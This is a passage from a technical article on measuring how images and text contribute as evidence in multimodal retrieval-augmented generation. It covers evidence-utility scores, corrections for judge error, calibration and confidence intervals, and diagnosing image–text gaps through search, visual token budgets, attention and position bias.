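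The shortcut works well for choosing images. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 65.6% of the MRAG-Bench questions correctly with one image selected by a two-billion-parameter model, slightly more than with the annotators' gold image. But the shortcut is an inadequate measure of whether an answer depended on the image, because it records one model's prediction that the image would help and doesn't compare answers with and without it.

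### The change in informative words

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEG-RAG*, do make that comparison, using a known correct answer *y*:

MEG(*d* | *x*) = S(*y* | *x*, *d*) − S(*y* | *x*)

*x* is the question and *d* is the retrieved item. S is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the informative words of the correct answer, each predicted from the words before it. Words such as "the" and "is" are easy to predict with or without evidence, so the method leaves out words that are common across the collection.

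Suppose the correct answer is "The lighthouse was automated in 1986" and its informative words are "lighthouse", "automated" and "1986". If t1 raises the probability of "1986" from 0.1 to 0.9 and leaves the other two unchanged, the score is (ln 0.9 − ln 0.1)/3, or 0.73. A misprint that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 scores −0.73, so unlike information gain, this score distinguishes help from harm.

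Wang and colleagues call an item useful if it scores above 0.2 and misleading if it scores below −0.2. A score of 0.2 means that the informative words became about 22% more probable on average. Of the items they scored to train a ranking model, 6.5% were useful, 12.9% were misleading and 80.6% were in between. They describe the last group as irrelevant or neutral, but it would also include any item that fully supports an answer the model already knew.

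An item can score high without supporting the claim. If the ferry chunk mentioned that a new boat entered service in 1986, the number alone might make "1986" more likely in the answer, although the chunk is neutral towards c4. The score also covers only the reference answer, which leaves out c5 and c6, the claims whose origin an evaluator would most like to know. Replacing *y* with the model's own answer would include them, but it would also reward items that encourage the model's errors.

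A document can also raise the probability of the correct answer without changing the answer the model gives. Chang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Semantic-Utility Gap in Multimodal RAG via Generator-in-the-Loop Alignment*, object that likelihood scores are computed by giving the model the earlier words of the correct answer, which it may never write by itself. They instead call a document useful if the model answers correctly when it receives that document, but an irrelevant document will then look useful if the model already knew the answer. They discard questions that the model answers correctly with every document they try, which removes the most obvious cases. Running the model without any document would catch the rest.

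Scoring items one at a time causes the same problem here as in the support table. I1 and the reworded t1, which establish the date only together, might each score near zero alone but greatly raise the probability of "1986" as a pair. Duplicates can cause the opposite error. I1 and t1 could each score highly for the bands, even though removing just one of them would make no difference. Measuring the effect of a group of items requires adding and removing them together.

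## Judge errors on images and on text

Nearly all measures of support depend on a judge's labels, and a judge may be better at reading text than images. If so, image and text scores can differ even when the evidence is equally good.

Two rates describe a judge's errors. The recognition rate *s* is the share of truly supported claims that the judge labels as supported. The false acceptance rate *f* is the share of unsupported claims that it labels as supported. If the evidence truly supports a share *p* of the claims, the judge will on average report a share *q*:

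q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose images and text each support half of the claims, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of the rest. It recognises 70% of the support in images and 90% of the support in text.

- Images: 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 37.5%
- Text: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 47.5%

The measured rates differ by 10 points although the true rates are equal. With the same judge, the false gap would be 16 points if images and text each supported 80% of the claims, and 2 points if each supported 10%. Judge errors can also reverse a real difference. If images supported 60% of the claims and text 50%, the measured rates would be 44% and 47.5%, so text would seem to support more claims than images.

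Overall accuracy is not enough to predict these effects. On an even mix of supported and unsupported claims, this judge labels 82.5% correctly when the evidence is an image. A judge that accepted 95% of the supported claims and 30% of the unsupported ones would have the same accuracy, but it would report an image rate of 62.5%, compared with 37.5% for this judge.

### RAG-Check's 91% match with human labels

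Mortaheb and colleagues collected 5,000 human-labelled samples to test RAG-Check's relevancy and correctness scores. To test correctness, they had a system retrieve five everyday photographs for each of 1,000 questions and write an answer. A person labelled each statement in the answers as correct, incorrect or subjective, and RAG-Check's correctness checker matched these labels 91% of the time.

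That figure combines both kinds of error, but another test measured them separately. The checker recognised 94.0% of correct statements and 80.6% of incorrect ones, so *s* is 0.940 and *f* is 0.194. If half of the statements in an answer were correct, it would report about 57% as correct. Its overall accuracy in this test was 87.5%. The higher match in the retrieval test doesn't necessarily mean that the checker worked better there, since the same error rates would produce a 91% match if about 78% of the statements were correct.

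Both tests used only images as evidence, so the results do not show whether the checker would do better or worse with text.

### MiRAGE's accuracy scores for text and video

Martin and colleagues tested several judges on both text and video. The table gives each judge's size in billions of parameters (B) and the share of claims it labelled correctly.

| Judge | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 64.0% | 22.1% |
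| Qwen2.5-Omni, 7B | 65.3% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 60.1% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 73.3% | 79.6% |
| CLUE, 3B | 63.9% | 74.6% |

Three of the five judges scored higher on video than on text, although the first row suggests a severe weakness with visual evidence. The two columns also use different data. The text claims come from a standard inference dataset and a study of Wikipedia's sources, and GPT-4o-mini, another language model, labeled the claims from the Wikipedia study. The video claims come from articles about videos. Differences in the claims or labels, rather than the type of evidence, could therefore explain a gap between the columns.

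Ordinary misreading can't explain a score as low as 22.1%, because half of the video claims were unsupported and random guessing would have scored about 50%. One possible cause is that the model often replied in a form the scoring program could not interpret.

The video scores are also a poor predictor of how well judges assess still images. The judges received one frame every two seconds, at 256 by 256 pixels, so they could miss brief events and small writing. A judge that receives a retrieved photograph at full resolution has neither problem.

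### The same data as a table and as a chart

A fairer comparison keeps the claims and information the same and changes only the format. In *Format Matters*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open VLMs on 162 claims from scientific papers, giving the data as either a text table or a chart. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and refuted claims.

Eleven of the twelve models did better with tables than with charts, and the other scored almost the same with both. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model with the 22.1% video score, scored 80.0 with tables and 58.3 with charts. The 72B version scored 86.3 with tables and 68.5 with charts. On a sample of 50 claims, one person scored 94.0 using the tables and another scored 96.0 using the charts, so the charts seem to have been readable.

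The difference was much smaller on a second set of 152 claims, which annotators wrote about charts from another collection. There the 72B model scored 92.1 with tables and 90.1 with charts, and the 7B model did better with charts (87.0 against 83.3). A judge's disadvantage measured on one set of charts therefore may not apply to another.

Results from 2026 are also mixed. *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses real claims from papers and creates unsupported cases by editing the table or figure, so a claim's label can't be guessed from its wording. The VLM o4-mini came close to human performance on tables, but every model tested was well behind people on figures. In a later competition on the same dataset, some teams' systems did better on tables and others on figures (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task*). Supplying the tables as structured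 text instead of pictures did not clearly help, although few teams tried both.

The competition measured pair accuracy, which counts a claim as correct only if the system labels both the original and the edited evidence correctly. The best result was 98.1%, but this overstates how well a judge would check a RAG answer, because the leading systems compared the two versions and used the fact that only one could support the claim. The best system that judged each version separately had a pair accuracy of 73.8% and labelled 86.5% of individual cases correctly. In one team's tests without the comparison, Claude Fable 5 reached a pair accuracy of 74.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 70.2%.

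### Judging photographs

*Seeing is Believing* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports both error rates for photographs. For its benchmark, 18 VLMs wrote 3,000 descriptions of objects, and three people labelled each description. The table shows how often two models accepted the descriptions.

| Judge | Correct descriptions accepted | Hallucinated descriptions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes or no | 93.9% | 68.6% |
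| GPT-4o, with an explanation | 81.6% | 46.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, yes or no | 0.9% | 1.2% |

GPT-4o accepted most of the hallucinated descriptions, while LLaVA-OneVision rejected nearly everything. Judge error could therefore raise or lower an image score, depending on which model is the judge. These error rates may be higher than they would be for minimal claims, because the descriptions average 16 words and a single wrong detail makes the whole description count as hallucinated.

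Some judges seem to make little use of the image. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, asked six VLMs to choose the better of two answers to a question about an image. Removing the image lowered accuracy by less than five points on both benchmarks, and in two cases accuracy rose slightly. The judges tended to choose the more informative answer. One judge chose an answer that invented a name for a park, although the same model, when asked directly, correctly answered that the picture did not show the name.

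Choosing between two answers differs from labelling one claim, so the effect may not be the same size in both tasks. But an evaluator can run a similar check on a support judge by withholding the image. If the judge still labels a claim about the picture as supported, that suggests it is relying on the wording.

Pictures of text can cause the opposite error. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions presented as images, added a manual check because its VLM judge sometimes marked down flawless samples.

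### How errors grow with the number of items

The combining rule lets false acceptances accumulate. With *k* items and independent errors, an unsupported claim passes with probability:

1 − (1 − f)^k

This can create a false gap between images and text when a system retrieves more of one than the other. Suppose it returned five images and ten text chunks, none of which supported any claim. If the judge had a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each pair, whether the item was an image or text, images would appear to support 23% of the claims and text 40%.

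The same thing happens when an evaluator counts useful items instead of supported claims. An irrelevant photograph has a 26% chance of counting towards the image hit rate if the answer makes six claims, and a 46% chance if it makes twelve. Longer answers can therefore raise the hit rate through judge errors alone.

These figures are probably too high for real judges, because a judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge that accepts a claim because it sounds plausible may accept it whichever image is shown. If the errors coincided completely, the chance of passing would stay at 5% however many items the judge checked. The results of Zou and colleagues suggest some overlap is likely, but an evaluator would have to measure it for the judge being used.

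### Calibrating images and text separately

If an evaluator knows a judge's error rates, the earlier formula can be rearranged to estimate the true share of supported claims:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Here *q* is the measured share, *s* is the recognition rate and *f* is the false acceptance rate. In the example, the corrected share is (0.375 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05) = 0.5 for images and (0.475 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.5 for text, so the false gap disappears. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Researchers first developed it for medical screening tests.

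It requires a calibration set, a sample of claims that both people and the judge have labelled. The human labels must be correct, and *s* must be greater than *f*. The judge's error rates must also be the same on the calibration set as on the claims under evaluation, although the share of supported claims can differ. The error rates can easily differ between the two sets, because they depend on the retrieved items. A judge will rarely accept a claim about a lighthouse based on an unrelated photograph, but it may often accept one if the photograph shows a similar lighthouse. The calibration set therefore needs a realistic mix of irrelevant and misleading items.

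People also have to label support specifically, because a judge that matches ratings of an article's overall quality could still be poor at checking support. In tests by Martin and colleagues, such quality ratings had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with human judgements of whether the videos supported the article's claims.

Another common mistake would be to use error rates for single pairs to correct labels that combine several items. Suppose each claim is checked against five images and five text chunks, and every supported claim has exactly one supporting item of each kind. If errors are independent, the measured rates in the example become 49% for images and 57% for text. Correcting them with the single-pair rates gives 68% for images and 61% for text. Both are too high, and the image rate is now higher than the text rate. The correct rates for whole claims are *s* = 0.76 for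 images, *s* = 0.92 for text and *f* = 0.23 for both, and correcting with these gives the true value of 50%. The easiest way to get these rates is to compare the judge's combined label for each claim with a human label based on all the retrieved images, and then do the same for text.

Using one calibration for both kinds of evidence can widen the false gap. If the evaluator used the average recognition rate of 80%, the corrected rates would be 43% for images and 57% for text, and the gap would grow from 10 points to 13. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar problem in a comparison of two language models on biology questions. With a shared calibration, the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

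Fiedler recommends reporting *s* − *f*, known as Youden's J, for each group before relying on a correction. In the example, J is 0.65 for images and 0.85 for text. For GPT-4o's yes-or-no labels on photographs, J is only 0.25, so a two-point error in the measured rate would become an error of about eight points after correction.

### Confidence intervals for the corrected rates

A corrected rate is uncertain because both the evaluation and the calibration use limited samples. Lee and colleagues combine these sources of uncertainty in an approximate variance:

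Var(p) = [ q(1 − q)/n + p²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (s − f)²

Here *n* is the number of claims evaluated, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of supported and unsupported claims in the calibration set. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 claims and hand-labels 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims for each kind of evidence. The 95% confidence intervals are then about 50% ± 9 points for images and 50% ± 6 points for text. If the samples are independent, the interval for the difference is 0 ± 11 points.

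Without the correction, an interval based only on the 1,000 claims would put text ahead by 10 ± 4 points, wrongly ruling out equal support. The corrected interval includes the true difference of zero but is too wide to detect a small real gap. More calibration labels would narrow it. In this example, labeling more supported image claims would help most, because the recognition rate for images is the largest source of uncertainty.

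These calculations treat every claim as independent, but claims from the same answer may share errors, and the evaluator checks the same claims against both images and text. A bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data, can account for this dependence if it resamples whole questions and keeps each question's image and text labels together.

### Checking claims against image regions

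Calibration corrects the average but not the individual labels. One way to improve those labels is to require the judge to locate what a claim describes. Guo and colleagues' VBackChecker either marks the matching pixels in the image or rejects the description and explains the conflict. For the lighthouse, it should mark the gallery for c2 and reject c6 because the cottage door is green.

A model can find an image region even when the description is wrong. GSVA, an earlier system that could also reject descriptions, accepted 99.3% of the correct descriptions in the benchmark and 99.5% of the hallucinated ones. Guo and colleagues therefore trained VBackChecker on 300,000 correct descriptions and 500,000 with errors such as a wrong colour or a missing object.

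VBackChecker accepted 60.9% of the correct descriptions and 35.9% of the hallucinated ones, giving it a J of 0.25. GPT-4o's J was also 0.25 with yes-or-no labels, but 0.35 with explanations. VBackChecker's overall accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for a version trained without the task of marking pixels, so locating the evidence helped. Because its two error rates are nearly equal, its raw score, the share of descriptions it accepts, is close to the true share when about half of the descriptions are correct. If 90% were correct, it would accept only 58%.

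Its accuracy was 67.3% on descriptions of up to five words and 59.1% on those of more than 50 words, which is another reason to split answers into short claims before checking them. The method suits claims about visible objects, but there is nothing obvious to mark when the claim is that something is absent.

Other methods also make the judge examine the image before deciding. Zou and colleagues had judges correct the candidate answers using the image and then compare the originals with the corrected version, which improved accuracy by up to 9.8%. In *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark of judges for systems that assist visually impaired people, explicitly extracting visual evidence also improved error diagnosis.

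### Using several judges

Taking a majority vote among judges reduces errors if the judges make different mistakes, but it does not make the labels equally accurate for images and text. With three independent judges, each with the error rates in the original example, the false acceptance rate falls from 5% to 0.7%. Recognition rises from 70% to 78% for images and from 90% to 97% for text. The measured rates are then 39.6% for images and 49.0% for text, so the false gap is still more than nine points.

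Real judges also share errors. Ho and colleagues found that most systems in the SciClaimEval competition struggled with the same cases, although at least one system got each case right. One team's system did relatively well on cases that most others got wrong. A judge like that would add more to a vote than one that makes the same errors as the rest.

Requiring two judges to agree does not remove shared errors either. In *When Figures Disagree with Text*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had six models review 31 full papers, each containing a known contradiction between a figure or table and the text. Two models then graded whether each review had identified the contradiction, and a review passed only if both accepted it. In a sample checked by hand, two people both agreed that the review had identified the contradiction in only 10 of the 19 accepted reviews that could be decided, and in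 none of the rejected ones. The graders therefore shared a tendency to be too lenient, which could be detected only by comparing their grades with the human labels.

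## What causes a gap between image and text evidence

Suppose an evaluator has corrected both scores for the judge's errors, and text still supports far more of the claims than images do. Four explanations are plausible:

- The collection contains the facts only in text.
- The collection also shows them in images, but the search misses those images.
- The search finds the images, but the model cannot read them.
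- The model can read the images, but follows the text when it has both.

Each of the four causes needs a different fix. For example, better search does not help a model that cannot read the results. All four causes also apply in reverse when images score higher than text.

In the lighthouse answer, images support three of the four supported claims and text supports two, because no retrieved text chunk mentions the gallery or the cottage. The gap comes from the collection if it has no text about them, but partly from the search if, for example, a history of the cottage ranked fourth, just outside the results. The support table is the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to change something and measure the gap again to find the cause.

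| Explanation | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The collection has the fact only in text | Keep only questions whose answers appear in both an image and a text | The gap closes |
| The search misses images | Give the model the gold images and gold text directly | The gap closes |
| The model cannot read the image | Give it the gold image alone, then a larger copy or an accurate transcription | It fails with the image alone and succeeds with the larger copy or the transcription |
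| The model prefers text | Give it the gold image alone, then add the text | It succeeds with the image alone and fails once the text is there |

An evaluation has to test whether a model can read a chart before testing whether it prefers text to images, because a model that cannot read the chart will also seem to prefer the text beside it.

### Facts that appear in only one form

Peng and colleagues designed UniDoc-Bench to show how much a system's results depend on where a fact appears. Its collection has about 70,000 pages from PDF documents in eight fields, including law, finance and health care. Of its 1,600 questions, a quarter need only text, a quarter need an image, a quarter need both and a quarter need a table. Evaluators can compare systems within each group, so a gap doesn't arise simply because most of the facts in a collection are in prose.

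The questions are hard to sort by the sources they need. Language models wrote them and labeled each one with its required sources, and human reviewers agreed with 84% of those labels. Captions can also contain the answers to questions that seem to need the image.

### Better search results, less complete answers

Peng and colleagues compared four kinds of search under the same protocol, with ten results per question and GPT-4.1 writing the answers. Text search retrieves chunks of text, and image search retrieves pictures of whole pages. Joint search uses one embedding model for both text and images, while fused search runs text search and image search separately and keeps the top five results from each.

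Recall here is measured over pages. Completeness is the share of facts in the reference answer that also appear in the system's answer, as judged by a language model.

| Search | Recall | Completeness, all questions | Completeness, questions that need an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 79.0% | 61.9% | 61.6% |
| Page images | 82.1% | 52.7% | 48.6% |
| Joint | 85.5% | 63.9% | 46.2% |
| Fused | 86.4% | 65.4% | 61.9% |

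The introduction to the same paper gives slightly different completeness scores, with text search ahead of joint search (65.3% against 64.1%). Fused search is best and image search worst in both sets of scores, but the order of text and joint search is uncertain.

Image search found more of the needed pages than text search did, but its answers were less complete. The contrast is sharpest on questions that need an image. For these questions, image search found 87.8% of the pages and text search found 72.4%, but completeness was 13 points higher with text search, so missed images cannot explain the lower completeness of image search's answers.

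A likelier explanation is that the "text" system also received images. When it retrieved a text chunk, it gave the model the figures and tables linked to that chunk, each as a separate picture. The image system gave the model whole pages, in which a chart might fill only a corner. The comparison is therefore less a test of images against text than of two ways of showing a model the same figure. Image search also returned more irrelevant pages, which Peng and colleagues think made the right information harder to pick out.

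Their results with gold evidence suggest that search explains only part of the gap. With fused search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a completeness of 86.3% on questions that need only text and 64.4% on those that need an image, a gap of about 22 points. With the gold evidence supplied, the scores were 92.3% and 75.6%, a gap of about 17 points. The gap was also about 17 points (82.3% and 65.1%) when the model received the gold pages only as pictures. A preference for the text format cannot be the cause there, because even the prose arrived as an image. The image questions may be harder, or the model may read printed words in a picture better than it reads charts.

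### When irrelevant text outranks the right image

Search can still cause a large gap when a system ranks images and text in one list. Even in a shared vector space, images tend to sit near other images and text near other text, so a typed question is usually closer to a text chunk than to an image with the same content.

*Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) shows the effect by gradually replacing text documents with screenshots of them. CLIP's retrieval score fell from 0.22 with all text to 0.02 when 99% of the documents were screenshots, then rose above 0.22 when all of them were. CLIP could match questions to screenshots well enough, but in the mixed collection the few remaining text documents outranked the correct screenshots.

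Newer encoders, like older ones, score text above images. *Chaos in the Text* (2026) tests CLIP-based retrievers and newer ones built on VLMs, with the same slides presented as text, as images and as both. Relevant text scored higher than the equivalent image, and for most questions irrelevant text outscored the relevant image.

An evaluator can check whether ranking causes the gap without running the answering model. If the gold image ranks high in a search of the images alone but drops out of the results when the index also contains text, the ranking is at fault. Fused search avoids this problem by reserving places in the results for both images and text.

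### Pictures against written summaries

Lumer, Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Modern Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, compared searching written descriptions of images with searching the images directly. They wrote 40 questions about one company's earnings calls, each requiring both a transcript passage and a slide to answer. One system gave the answering model GPT-5's summaries of the slides, and the other gave it the slides themselves.

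Six OpenAI models wrote answers with each system, and GPT-5 chose the better answer of each pair on six criteria. For the answers that GPT-5 itself wrote, the slides won by these margins:

| Criterion | Slides | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No unsupported additions | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Correct numbers | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Correctness | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Nothing missing | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Conciseness | 0.90 | 0.10 |
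| Clarity | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The first row shows that GPT-5 preferred the answer based on slides in 90% of pairs. Lumer and colleagues interpret this as showing that the slides prevented unsupported additions 90% of the time, but both answers in a pair, or neither, could contain unsupported claims. GPT-5 also wrote the summaries and the answers it judged.

The other five models showed much smaller differences. Averaged over all six models and all six criteria, the slides won 61.2% of the comparisons, and for GPT-5-mini the comparisons split evenly. A model seems to benefit from slides only if it can read them well.

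The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of the search from the effect of the form of the evidence, because the systems used different embedding models and both changed. Recall in the top five results was nearly the same (0.55 for slides and 0.54 for summaries), although direct search ranked the right items higher. Most of the difference in the answers therefore probably came from the form of the evidence rather than the search, but with 40 questions this is a weak inference.

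*Pix2Evidence* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately. Its system searches screenshots of Wikipedia pages. The table shows the share of SimpleQA's factual questions that the system answered correctly.

| Form used for the search | Form given to the model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Image and text | Image and text | 73.4% |
| Image and text | Text | 71.9% |
| Image and text | Image | 67.9% |
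| Image | Image | 69.0% |
| Text | Image and text | 66.2% |
| Text | Image | 60.6% |

When the model always received images, searching by image instead of by text raised the score by 8.4 points, so that gain came from the search. When the search stayed the same, giving the model text instead of images added 4.0 points, a difference due to the model.

The small VLM that answered the questions had also transcribed the screenshots. It answered more accurately from its own transcription than from the screenshots, even though it could evidently recognise most of the words in them. A model can therefore fail to use an image even when it can recognise what is in it.

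### How many visual tokens the model receives

A VLM resizes an image, cuts it into small squares and turns each square into a visual token, which it processes much like a piece of a word. *Loud and Clear* (Jo, Jang and Mo, 2026) tests how much this step matters once the search has succeeded. In the model used, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a budget of 1,000 tokens (1K) allows about a million pixels for all of a question's pages combined.

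The model received the correct pages for 1,623 questions about scientific papers, and only the budget changed. Accuracy rose from 65.74% at 1K to 80.96% at 32K, then levelled off. On a second set of 1,488 questions about other kinds of documents, it rose from 42.47% to a peak of 55.98% at 8K.

An evaluator who had tested only the 1K setting might have concluded that the model was bad at using visual evidence. Many systems run close to that setting. Jo and colleagues adapted the image settings of five earlier document systems to the same model and found that these settings would supply between about 700 and 2,700 tokens per question on these pages, the range in which accuracy rose fastest. This does not show that the original systems lost accuracy, since each used a different model.

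The extra tokens did not help equally in every form. The table shows accuracy on the scientific papers.

| How the budget was spent | 1K | 4K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One larger image of each page | 65.7% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Repeated copies of each page | 65.7% | 69.6% | 71.5% | 72.8% |
| Blank images added | 65.7% | 66.6% | 69.0% | 69.1% |
| Each page cut into four tiles | 53.4% | 66.4% | 69.4% | 69.1% |

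Enlarging a page preserves finer detail and gives the model more tokens to process it. To separate these effects, Jo and colleagues shrank each page to the 1K size and then enlarged the blurred copy to 16K. The enlarged copy contained no more information than the small one, but accuracy rose from 65.74% to 78.31%. Using a sharp image at 16K added only 1.67 points more.

On the scientific papers, about 88% of the gain between 1K and 16K came from the extra tokens and 12% from the extra detail. On the other documents, the split was 68% and 32%. Print too blurred to read therefore explains only the smaller part of the gain. For most of these questions, the small image already contained enough information, but the model could not extract it from so few tokens.

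### Making the evidence stand out on the page

Jo and colleagues also tested whether pointing the model to the right part of the page helps. They kept the total at 16K tokens and used the annotators' evidence boxes to choose the regions.

| What the model received | Scientific papers | Other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pages | 79.98% | 55.24% |
| Pages with everything else painted white | 82.01% | 56.05% |
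| Crops of the evidence alone | 81.45% | 51.55% |
| Pages and crops | 83.73% | 52.62% |
| OCR text of the evidence alone | 53.97% | 53.16% |
| Pages and OCR text of the evidence | 82.87% | 56.12% |

Adding crops raised scores by 3.75 points on the scientific papers but lowered them by 2.62 on the other documents. In one case, a crop separated a list from its column heading, and the model assigned items to the wrong list. Whitening out the surroundings and adding OCR text each helped on both sets, but the gains on the other documents are small enough to be due to chance.

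Whitening part of a page can correct an answer even though it adds no detail. In one example, the question asked how many economic concepts a passage listed. The introduction listed four, but the abstract on the same page named three, and the model answered "three". With the abstract whitened, it answered "four". The model had probably answered from the wrong part of the page rather than misread the passage. A support measure that treats a page as one item would have counted both answers as supported.

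Poor text extraction can lower the text score even when the search and the answering model work correctly. On the scientific papers, the model scored 26 points lower with OCR text from exactly the right regions than with whole pages. The OCR tool did not rebuild the tables, so their rows and columns were lost.

These tests used the annotators' boxes, which a working system would not have. For ordinary use, Jo and colleagues enlarged the retrieved pages and added OCR text from regions that the search model scored as relevant. With the same search and the same answering model, accuracy rose from 69.19% to 78.07% on the scientific papers, from 46.61% to 49.70% on the other documents, and from 41.61% to 45.83% on a third benchmark. Enlarging the pages produced most of the gain on the first two. At the smallest token budget, the method lowered accuracy on the scientific papers by about three points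 because the OCR text left too few tokens for the page images.

### Errors that a larger image may not fix

Models misread some images that are clear to a person. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path made up 31%, and miscounting 23%. An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second AI judge, from another company, put the visual share at 72%.

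The 73% is a share of the errors, which corresponds to about 12% of all 18 models' answers to questions with images. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of all the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so errors should be less common on ordinary questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people, also reports consistent weaknesses.

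The effect of reasoning effort is more useful for diagnosis. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered all four versions of a question correctly on all four tries. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced this score by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision tasks. If a model still answers a question about a chart incorrectly after reasoning for longer, but answers correctly when given a larger image, it probably had trouble reading the chart rather than drawing conclusions from it.

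### When retrieved text spoils a correct answer

A model's preference for text is easiest to see when it reads an image correctly, then changes its answer after receiving some text. Jung and Wang (2026) call this "recorruption" in *The Cost of Context*. In their tests, the images come with the question and only the text is retrieved, so the results apply less directly to retrieved images.

| Images and model | Score without text | Score with text | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
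|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MedGemma-4B | 63.8% | 66.3% | 28.0% | 13.6% |
| People at work, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.9% | 84.3% | 26.6% | 5.4% |
| Satellite images, SkySenseGPT-7B | 68.9% | 65.7% | 44.7% | 24.8% |

(The X-ray scores allow partial credit, so the last two columns there are average gains and losses.)

Most of the changes cancel out in the overall scores. On the satellite images, the text added 13.9 points by correcting errors and removed 17.1 by making correct answers wrong, for a net loss of about three points.

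Not all of the spoiled answers show a preference for text over images. Jung and Wang describe the text as accurate, but for the X-rays and satellite images they mixed the right document with four distractors. A model that followed a distractor chose the wrong text, which is a somewhat different fault from ignoring the image.

The photographs of people at work avoid this problem. The models had to write a short story about the person using "he" or "she", and the text was an encyclopedia introduction to the occupation that did not mention gender. Adding the text made 5.4% of the correct answers wrong and 26.6% of the wrong answers right, although it contained nothing that could have helped. Some of these changes may have happened only because answers vary when a prompt changes, and a control with irrelevant text of the same length would show how many.

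### Attention to the image

Jung and Wang explain recorruption by a loss of attention to the image. They look at the moment just before the model writes its first word, when it distributes attention weights that add up to 1 over everything in its input. Their two measures are:

Mass = the sum of the weights on the image's tokens

Sharpness = 1 − H / ln(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of image tokens, and H is the entropy of their attention weights, rescaled to sum to 1. Sharpness is 0 if the model spreads its attention evenly over the image and 1 if a single token receives all of it.

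Suppose the photograph I1 had only four tokens, with weights of 0.12, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02. The mass is 0.20. The rescaled weights are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their entropy is 1.09, so the sharpness is 1 − 1.09/1.39, or 0.21.

Adding text lowered both measures in the models that Jung and Wang examined. A fall in mass means little by itself, because sharing the same total attention among more tokens dilutes the image's share. If adding text only halved the four image weights, they would become 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The mass would drop to 0.10, but the sharpness would stay at 0.21. A fall in sharpness is therefore the better evidence, since dilution alone cannot cause it.

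Even so, attention is a poor guide to individual answers. Jung and Wang found that attention mass and sharpness were statistically indistinguishable between answers that the text had made wrong and those that stayed correct. They conclude that many of the correct answers were lucky, because the model copied from the end of the text, where the right information happened to be. The finding could also mean that these measures have little to do with whether the model uses the image.

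Changing the attention directly is a stronger test. Jung and Wang moved the mass and sharpness of the image's attention back towards their levels without text, and reduced attention to the beginning or end of the text where it was excessive. The score rose from 84.3% to 88.6% on the images of people at work and from 66.3% to 68.3% on the X-rays. On the satellite images it rose from 65.7% to 66.3%, still below the 68.9% the model scored without text. Lost attention to the image seems to be a cause in the first two cases and at most a minor one in the third.

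### A preference for position

A model can also seem to prefer text because of where the text sits in the prompt. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who is in the Spotlight*, gave models one gold item and two distractors, and moved the gold item between the beginning, middle and end. They used text passages, charts, and pairs of images and paragraphs. These are GPT-4o's scores:

| Evidence | Gold item first | In the middle | Last |
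|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 50.8% | 45.1% | 46.8% |
| Charts | 73.3% | 70.6% | 81.3% |
| Image and paragraph pairs | 75.6% | 70.2% | 74.6% |

GPT-4o was least accurate in each case when the gold item was in the middle. For charts, moving the gold item from the middle to the end raised accuracy by almost 11 points. With 20 charts instead of three, the difference in accuracy between good and bad positions grew to about 15 points.

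Yao and colleagues conclude that combining images and text strengthens position bias. The three open models they tested showed this effect, mostly by small margins, but GPT-4o was less sensitive to position with mixed evidence than with text or charts alone. All four models date from 2024.

Many systems always present image and text evidence in the same order. If the images always fall in the middle of the prompt and the text at the end, a preference for the end will look like a preference for text. Running each question twice, with the order reversed the second time, separates the two. The gap is a position effect if it reverses with the order, but not if it favors the same kind of evidence both times.

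### The chart result of 81 against 17

In the chart result from Ji and Ng, 81% of the retrieved images and 17% of the retrieved text chunks supported something in Phi-4's answers. Images gave support more often than text here, so each explanation has to apply in the opposite direction.

The gap may disappear after correcting for judge error, since the judge can wrongly accept irrelevant charts and count them as hits. Ruling this out requires knowing the judge's error rates on charts and on chart text.

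The number of items may also explain some of the gap. If a question came with one chart and five text chunks, and only the chart and one gold chunk supported any claims, the hit rates would be 100% for images and 20% for text even for a perfect answer. But irrelevant items do not affect the claim shares, and the published gaps between those shares are also large (54.5 and 59.5 points), so item counts probably do not explain all of it.

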